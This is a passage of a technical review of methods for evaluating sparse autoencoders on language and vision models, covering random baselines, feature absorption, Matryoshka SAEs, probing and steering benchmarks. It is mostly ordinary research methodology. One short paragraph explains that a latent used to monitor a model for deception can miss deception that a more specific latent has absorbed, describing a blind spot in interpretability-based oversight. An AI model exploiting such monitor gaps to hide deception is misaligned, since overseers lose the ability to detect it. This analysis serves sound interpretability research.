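Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE and was then scored on the fuzzing test using those descriptions. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random networks was smaller in larger models. So the test can detect when there is nothing consistent to describe, but in large models it doesn't reliably distinguish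 trained networks from random ones.

Heap and colleagues write that automated scores distinguished trained from random networks in the 2023 experiment. This claim is hard to reconcile with the higher median that Bricken and colleagues reported for the shuffled network.

The example latents help explain the overlap. One latent from layer 20 of a fully random 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama generated a far more abstract description, that the latent responds to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

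Heap and colleagues measured this difference by computing how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. They took the examples on which the latent fires most strongly, found each token's share p of the total activation, and calculated the entropy, −Σ p ln p. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1.

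In trained networks the entropy rose with depth, while in random networks it tended to stay lower. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. It is more informative when combined with the score. In the largest random networks, latents that covered more tokens generally had worse descriptions, while the trained network also had latents that covered many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. These latents are the best candidates for learned concepts, but they don't show up in averages over a dictionary.

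The average automated score also depends little on the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, which had 64 latents per dimension and 32 active. The smaller SAEs and the standard ones still received similar automated scores.

### How structure survives random weights

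Text is already sparse, because any particular word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse sums of directions, x = z·D, where the rows of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

x·W = z·(D·W)

Multiplying by W leaves the strengths z unchanged and replaces the rows of D with new directions, the rows of D·W. An SAE could therefore find the same sparse structure after the multiplication as before it, even though W was never trained.

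Nonlinear layers complicate this argument. Heap and colleagues passed synthetic sparse data and unstructured Gaussian data through a small random network with one hidden layer, then trained SAEs on the outputs. At the same explained variance, the codes for the sparse data were only slightly sparser than those for the Gaussian data, although the difference was much larger before the data passed through the network. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity. The researchers leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text explains more of their results.

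In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because its sparse units, such as words, already correspond to meanings, whereas a useful chess concept like a knight fork needn't be sparse. If they are right, random networks score well mainly on concepts that are visible in the input.

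Heap and colleagues first released their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the new title criticizes the metrics. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder rows stay at random values, and training adjusts the encoder.
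- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder row can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher. The encoder trains freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder columns stay at random values, and training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and three other tests. In the automated test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents and predicted which of 100 passages would activate each one (random guessing would score 0.5). In the probing test, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then trained a simple classifier on one or five of them.

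The remaining test, RAVEL, measures whether editing the latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. The SAE encodes the activation vectors for "Paris" and "Tokyo". A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the decoder converts the edited latents back into an activation vector. The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still continues "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

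The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. In cells with two numbers, the first is for BatchTopK and the second is for JumpReLU. The automated scores are for BatchTopK only.

| SAE | Explained variance | Automated score | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
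| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.58 | – | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.61 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on automated scoring (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The scoring and editing results come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing result from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.13 lower on five-latent probing with BatchTopK, and the frozen decoder scores 0.17 lower on RAVEL.

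RAVEL scores also need to be compared with 0.5, not 0. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would never change the intended attribute and would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. We can't tell from these similar scores whether training matters, because none of the edits worked much better than doing nothing.

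### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), while most decoder rows had moved little from their random starting directions. They suggest that SAEs achieve most of their performance by making small adjustments to random directions.

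A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a large adjustment, however. Let r be a row's starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The row

0.8·r + 0.6·u

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with u is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature direction is nearly at right angles to a given starting direction, so the row can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever feature training favours. With 73,728 starting directions to choose from, the best one for a given feature would allow about 0.67.

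Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any row. That rules out a row matching the feature exactly, but not a partial match of 0.6. For comparison, BatchTopK SAEs had average matches of 0.32 to 0.49 on the synthetic benchmark with known directions.

Partial matches also add up when several latents are combined. If ten rows share the same learned part u and their random parts are at right angles to one another, their sum has a cosine of 0.92 with u. RAVEL's mask can select many latents at once, so it can make a clean edit even when each row is noisy. The soft-frozen SAE's success on RAVEL therefore doesn't show that random directions are enough.

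A high RAVEL score is still weak evidence that individual rows stand for concepts. When the cosine limit was raised to 0.95, at least 90% of each row's squared length came from its random start. The BatchTopK SAE's RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and its one-latent probing accuracy to 0.64, while explained variance fell to 0.69. A decoder row that is mostly random is unlikely to be the direction of a single concept, yet a dictionary of such rows does nearly as well on RAVEL as a trained one.

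The automated and probing tests use only the latents' activations, which depend on the encoder. The soft-frozen and frozen-decoder SAEs both have trained encoders, so their scores on these tests don't come from random detectors. The frozen-encoder SAE is the right control for these tests.

### What the frozen encoder can do

About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had automated scores above 0.7. Each of these latents detects an untrained direction, and training adapted only the threshold and decoder to it. Some of the best latents from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs had descriptions such as "names of sports teams" and "words expressing kindness".

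A random detector could look meaningful for ordinary reasons. Activation vectors for similar text tend to lie close together, so the vectors that extend furthest along a random direction may come mostly from one kind of text. A high threshold then removes everything else. The examples were also chosen from the best of the 200 latents tested.

A score of 0.7 is modest, since it means 30 wrong predictions in 100. The latent for assorted nouns that Paulo and colleagues listed also reached 0.7 on one of their tests. So a score of 0.7 isn't convincing evidence that an SAE has learned a concept, but the trained SAE's average of 0.90 is much harder to attribute to random detectors.

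Probing gives a rough idea of how much training the encoder adds. Guessing scores 0.5, a single latent from the frozen random encoder scores 0.64, and one from the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.72. Random encoder columns therefore achieve more than 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Part of this comes from choosing the best latent out of tens of thousands, because some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. With five latents, the random encoder achieves about two thirds of the improvement, so the effect isn't limited to single latents.

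The frozen decoder gets even closer, at 0.69, but its rows are somewhat related to the data because the researchers drew random directions with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew directions uniformly instead, BatchTopK's probing accuracy fell to 0.67 and its explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

The results were less clear for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs for CLIP by looking at the images that activated their rarely firing latents. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were visibly more coherent than untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

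### Can the tests detect a difference?

A near-tie could mean that the SAEs are equally good or that the test is too noisy to tell them apart. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times. Across baselines, layers and models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs per version, the other comparisons don't show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

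In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured the noise in these tests by scoring the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. On one-latent probing, two single scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, needs a difference of only 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained and frozen SAEs.

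Probing can also give nearly the same score to dictionaries of different quality. On synthetic data with known directions, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the classifier could use 16 latents to detect one feature. Yet the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' decoder rows and the matching true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Probing and automated scoring also don't use the decoder rows. Shuffling the rows among the latents would leave both scores unchanged, because each latent would still fire on the same inputs, even though almost every latent would now add the wrong vector to the reconstruction.

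In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract of their ICML 2026 version, they wrote instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They describe the work as a call for stricter evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each test.

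## Tests against labelled concepts

For the ratings described so far, researchers start from a latent and look for a description that fits it. They can also start from a concept, label many inputs for it, and look for a latent that fires on the inputs that contain it. Because the labels don't depend on the latent, researchers can count the inputs the latent misses as easily as those on which it fires wrongly. These tests therefore measure sensitivity as well as specificity.

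### Probes and single latents

The usual standard of comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors from the network. It has one weight per dimension and a bias, and it predicts that the concept is present when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. If a probe classifies new examples accurately, a single direction is enough to read the concept from the activation vectors, although the network may not use that direction.

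Single-latent probing gives the classifier only the activation of one latent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include it among the eight tests in *SAEBench*, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs. For this test, they use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. They choose the latent for each task by comparing average activations on texts with and without the concept, as Korznikov and colleagues do in their probing test.

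Every SAE did clearly better than the same procedure applied to entries of the activation vector, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. But different SAEs had similar scores, and SAEs with frozen random parts come close to trained ones on this kind of test.

Full probes also need a control. On Pythia-1B, probes reached 94% accuracy with activations from the trained network and 84% with activations from the same network before training. Much of a probe's success can therefore come from information already visible in the text.

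### First letters

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, chose the first letter of a word as their concept because its labels are indisputable. Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter somewhere, because it can complete prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a probe for each letter on the activation vector at the word itself, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.

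To find a latent for each letter, they compared the direction of that letter's probe with every encoder column and took the latent with the highest cosine similarity. Usually only one or two latents stood out clearly. Choosing latents by single-latent probing gave nearly the same results. They repeated this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which gave 26 latents per SAE.

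SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those with a high L0 had the opposite. Chanin and colleagues combined the two rates into the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity ÷ (specificity + sensitivity)

which is high only if both rates are high. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second half. The best value also depended on the letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

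No SAE matched the linear probes, which is unsurprising because only the probes were trained on the labels. The words that the latents missed are more informative than the gap itself.

In one SAE for layer 3, the latent for S fires on most words that begin with S (F1 of 0.81), but not on "short", which the probe classifies correctly. A different latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder row has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine. But this latent fires about five times as strongly as the S latent, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

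Chanin and colleagues tested whether this small component matters by setting the "short" latent to zero and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. It fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they removed the S direction from the latent's decoder row before zeroing the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, the model was getting the first letter from the "short" latent's component along the S direction. They call this feature absorption.

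### Why training causes absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "the word *short*", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation vector is p for other words that start with S, and p + c for "short". An SAE can represent these vectors in at least two ways:

| | General latent: column, row | Specific latent: column, row | Strengths on "short" | L1 cost on "short" |
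|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | p, p | c, c | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | p − c, p | √2·c, (p + c)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbed version, the general latent's reading on "short" is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't fire. The specific latent's reading is √2, and √2 times its decoder row is p + c, exactly the right vector. On other S words, the general latent reads 1 and the specific latent reads 0, which is also right. Both versions reconstruct everything perfectly, but absorption reduces the number of active latents on "short" from two to one and the L1 cost from 2 to 1.41. (Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't fix the length of decoder rows, so the cost there falls to 1.)

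Training can also move gradually from one version to the other. Suppose the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of p. On "short", the general latent then fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at √(1 + δ²). The total penalty falls continuously as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

After absorption, each latent has one vector that stands for a single concept and one that mixes two. The general latent's decoder row still writes "starts with S", but its encoder column detects "starts with S and isn't *short*". The specific latent's encoder column still detects "short", but its decoder row writes both "short" and "starts with S". The cosine between column and row falls from 1 to 0.71 in both latents, even though the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as the single-concept interpretation assumes.

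This works because the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If "short" sometimes began with another letter, the specific latent would wrongly add the S direction in those cases.

Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one. This caused absorption, in which the common feature's latent did not fire on inputs that contained both features. The latent therefore missed a fifth of the inputs containing the common feature, which gave it a sensitivity of 80%, although its specificity was 100%. The SAE still recovered the other two features.

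These are the same frequencies as in the music and opera example, where an SAE with one latent blended the two features. Adding a second latent removes the reason for blending but makes absorption possible.

Absorption can also be partial. In another version, the common feature varied in strength. When both features had strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22, matching the formula above for δ = 0.78. The general latent stopped firing when the common feature fell to 0.75, presumably because the specific latent was already adding slightly too much of that feature.

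Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. In a slightly larger test, a BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty, also absorbed a feature. Firing one latent instead of two leaves room for another latent to fire, which improves the reconstruction.

### How common absorption is

To count cases of absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. (A letter can have several main latents, for example one for "L" and another for "l".) They counted a word as a case if ablation showed that one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and that latent's direction had a small positive cosine with the probe. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets for Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in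 larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

This count is probably too low, since it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. For each word, let M be how much of the probe's direction the main latents add to the reconstruction, and A how much other latents add. If the main latents add less of this direction than the activation vector contains, the absorption score is

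A ÷ (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. With full absorption of "short" the score is 1, and in the partial example it is 0.78. The final score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

The published settings count any other latent that adds even a small positive amount of the probe's direction. An unrelated latent might do this because its decoder row happens to overlap with the probe, so part of the score could be ordinary interference. The score is better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many words are affected.

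As Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every SAE design they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also got worse in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Automated interpretability scores generally improved over the same range.

Those two trends are compatible because the automated test is bad at finding missed inputs. For each latent, it uses four passages on which the latent fires and ten random ones. A latent for S that misses "short" is tested on that word only if the word appears in a random passage. So a description can get a high score even if the latent misses many inputs that fit it.

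### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive for absorption. Each nested group in a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input without the later latents, so a general latent in an early group can't rely on a later, more specific one.

Suppose the latent for S is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If the S latent fires on "short", the first group outputs p, and its squared error is ‖c‖² = 1. Absorption now increases this error to ‖p + c‖² = 2, because the S latent doesn't fire and the first group outputs nothing for this word.

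On synthetic data with a tree of general and specific features, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features, whereas a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly the correct directions. Bussmann and colleagues also give an example of absorption from a small network trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

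In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores on Gemma-2-2B. They also did best in a test of whether a few latents isolate a concept. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so that the classifier relied partly on gender. They set the 20 latents most relevant to gender to zero and measured how much better the classifier identified professions in a balanced set. If absorption has spread the gender direction over many latents, zeroing 20 won't be enough to remove it. As dictionaries grew, results on this test generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs and got worse for most other designs.

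Matryoshka SAEs take somewhat longer to train and reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Their advantage in the gender test also didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce the known problems of SAEs but don't fully solve them.

Less absorption also doesn't mean the decoder rows are correct. The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a small SAE with too few latents, the condition that produces feature hedging. The S latent could lower the first group's error if its decoder row leaned towards c. That would be consistent with Matryoshka SAEs ranking last at recovering known directions on SynthSAEBench.

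### Words with several meanings

A word's first letter is the same in every context, so it can't test whether latents respond to meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, the meanings differ, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. The researchers compared the latents that fired most strongly on the word in each sentence. Ideally, these would be the same latent when the meanings match and different latents when they don't.

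The decoder rows in the paper's examples fit the meanings fairly well. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, the strongest latent promoted tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", while the strongest latent for "space" meaning a gap promoted "Layout" and "occupied".

Across GPT-2 small SAEs, accuracy rose with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 latents per dimension. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the newer designs were meant to improve the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. By default, the researchers trained the SAEs on the same kind of sentences they used for testing, so the ranking may not hold for SAEs trained on general text.

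From about the sixth layer onwards, different meanings more often had different strongest latents. (The paper calls this rate "specificity", but this report uses the word differently.) But an SAE whose latents fire at random gets the best possible result on this measure, because the same latent is almost never strongest twice. The increase is therefore evidence of better separation only if the same meaning still tends to have the same strongest latent. For example, SAEs trained on attention outputs separated different meanings best but had a lower F1 score than SAEs trained elsewhere in the same layer.

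Failing this test doesn't make a latent polysemantic either. A latent that fires on the word "space" in every context responds to one concept, the word itself. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest latent may represent something other than the word's meaning.

### Annotated images

People have already labelled large collections of images in detail. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2.

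For each concept, they found the latent with the highest F1 score. They also built groups of up to three latents, adding at each step the latent that best covered the images the group still missed, and counted the concept as detected if any latent in the group fired. Groups did better than single latents, as you'd expect if several latents share a concept. But on the bird attributes, even the groups scored well below linear probes. Scores were higher for objects, which the researchers attribute to the object categories being fewer, broader and more distinct.

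Two choices probably make the latents look worse than they are. A latent counts as firing at any strength above zero, so weak activations reduce its specificity, whereas a probe learns its own cutoff. The grouping rule also joins latents only with "or". If one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies, detecting a striped belly requires both to fire, but "or" would also accept striped wings.

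Klotz and colleagues then tested whether the matched latents respond to the attribute itself. They used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the attribute's latents switched on when it was added and off when it was removed. With TopK SAEs on CLIP, agreement with the bird annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. So a latent that agrees with the labels may be responding to something else, such as a species that has a spotted breast. That latent would match the label "spotted breast" in ordinary photographs but not respond when the editing model adds spots to a bird of another species.

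### A monosemanticity score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose a score that asks whether a concept has one good latent and needs no others. Let a be the accuracy of the best single latent and b the accuracy of the best one after that latent is removed. Let g be the average gain in accuracy from adding more latents to the first. For one concept, the score is

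a × [2(a − b) + (1 − g)] ÷ 2

If the best latent is always right and the others are no better than guessing, a = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 0, so the score is 1. If two identical latents are always right, removing one changes nothing, and the score falls to 0.5.

In tests on toxic language, Shakespearean style and private information, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* reports an average score of 0.27 for ordinary SAEs. This is close to 0.25, the score when no latent carries any information about a concept and the two classes are balanced (a = b = 0.5 and g = 0). But a latent with an accuracy of 70% can also score 0.27, if the next best reaches 69% and adding more latents gains 25 points on average. The score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a concept is missing from the latents or spread over many of them.

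This may help explain why Klotz and colleagues found that the score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones on the bird photographs, though it did better on everyday scenes. Pach and colleagues' image-similarity score differed little between trained and untrained SAEs on either set. Agreement with the labels and the response to edits were both clearly lower for untrained SAEs.

Härle and colleagues also trained an SAE with a few latents reserved for labelled concepts, penalizing each reserved latent for firing without its concept or failing to fire with it. This raised the average score to 0.52, but the toxicity score only to 0.37. An SAE can thus be trained to have a latent that matches a concept much more closely than the one it learns by default. But this training required labels, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary SAE would learn such a latent.

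### When a probe beats a latent

If SAE latents matched concepts well, they should make good inputs for classifiers, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results.

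Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data, while single latents did much worse. A group of about 20 latents fit the training data but was less reliable on new kinds of request. Absorption could produce this pattern, because a group of specialized latents might cover the harmful requests seen in training and miss others. The team made SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

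Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Training a probe requires someone to name the concept and label examples first, whereas an SAE can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. A latent can be useful for this even if it misses some examples of its concept. Anyone who looked at the S latent would correctly guess that Gemma represents first letters, even though the latent doesn't activate on "short".

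The probing results also don't show that the network lacks these concepts, or even that the SAE has lost them. In the "short" example, the activation vector contains p in full, and a probe along p gives 1 on every S word. The SAE's reconstruction is perfect, so it contains p too. A classifier that outputs yes when either latent fires makes no mistakes, although one that uses a single latent does. A real SAE may also lose some information, because its reconstruction leaves out part of the activation vector. Comparing a probe on the original activations with one on the reconstruction would measure that loss, but comparing a probe with a single latent doesn't separate it from the effects of splitting and absorption.

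The results of labelled tests also depend on the choice of concept. A latent with a low score for "spotted breast" might match a concept that nobody annotated. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit is monosemantic if it corresponds to a single variable that matters in the network's computation, and if splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation. By that standard, a match with human labels, like many other criteria, would be only inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic.

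The missed inputs still matter to anyone using latents to monitor a model. A latent labelled "deception" may be good evidence of deception when it fires. But deception may also be taking place when it doesn't fire, because a more specific latent may have absorbed that kind of deception.

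## Removing latents and steering with decoder rows

Labelled tests show when a latent fires, but not whether the rest of the network uses the latent's output. To test this, researchers change the activation vector along the latent's decoder row, run the rest of the network and look at the output. For example, changes along the row of an "Arabic script" latent might mainly affect predictions of Arabic text. Standard SAE training doesn't take the later layers into account, so the SAE would not have been trained to produce this effect.

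Write d_i for row i of the decoder. Researchers make three kinds of edit:

- Ablation: x′ = x − z_i·d_i
- Addition: x′ = x + α·d_i
- Clamping: x′ = x + (α − z_i)·d_i

Clamping sets the latent to a strength α, however strongly it was firing, and ablation is clamping to zero. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) encode x, replace z_i with α, decode, and add back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The other latents' contributions cancel, which leaves the third formula. Addition and clamping are both forms of steering. Ablation and clamping use the encoder only to compute z_i, and addition doesn't use it.

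### Arabic text and the Golden Gate Bridge

When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic-script latent throughout a short passage, the one-layer model got worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop. Its predictions worsened more where the latent had fired more strongly. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and clamped the latent at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script.

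The best-known case comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

No ordinary text drives the latent to that strength. The latent also fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's own automatic rating classed the median text where the latent fires as irrelevant to the bridge. The experiment therefore supports the label at extreme strengths but provides little evidence about what the latent contributes when it fires weakly.

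Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these early experiments as qualitative and follows them with a study of social biases. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the bias study showed that steering a latent can have effects that one wouldn't predict from the text it fires on.

### AxBench

A few successes don't tell us how often steering works. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. For methods that learn from labelled examples, they prepared 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

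They used a latent's encoder column to detect its concept and its decoder row to steer. They added the row at 14 strengths while the model answered ten instructions per concept. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. They used half the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the score.

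The table shows averages over the four places. Detection is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
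| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Because the marks are whole numbers, an answer's overall score is either zero or at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five in six SAE-steered answers got a zero for the concept, the instruction or the fluency.

Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts. Difference in means is a fairer comparison. It is just the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and it outperformed the decoder rows, though it had labelled examples that the SAE lacked.

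Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. So a latent whose encoder column detects a concept well doesn't necessarily have a decoder row that produces it.

The linear probe shows the same split more sharply, with nearly the best detection and the worst steering in the table. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, a probe is a filter, whereas a difference in means is a pattern, because it records how the activation vector changes when the concept is present. (Probes don't always steer badly, as results on Llama-2-7B will show.)

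However, AxBench tests each latent together with its label. If a latent is wrongly labelled "medical text", steering with its decoder row should fail to produce medical text, even if the row stands for some other single concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels are biased towards individual tokens over abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor result.

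### Choosing latents by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many of the AxBench latents were the wrong ones to steer with. For each latent, they start from the 20 tokens that its decoder row promotes most, according to the unembedding matrix, and compute two scores.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they steer the model after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens then ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is how much steering raises

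(1 − r/V)·p

They scored 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

The examples suggest that this is a milder problem for the single-concept interpretation than it first appears, even though it seems to separate what a latent detects from what it writes. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and its decoder row promotes variants of "primary", so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 18, fires on "contact" and makes the model write "lenses".

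Both rows apparently carry information about which word is at the current position, and the later layers use it to predict what usually follows. That is consistent with a single concept, though not the concept "say *primary*", which is what counting words in the output would detect. Conversely, a latent in layer 22 makes the model write about hair but has an input score of zero. This would happen if it fired on the words just before "hair", and "hair comes next" is arguably one concept too.

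Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with high enough output scores:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
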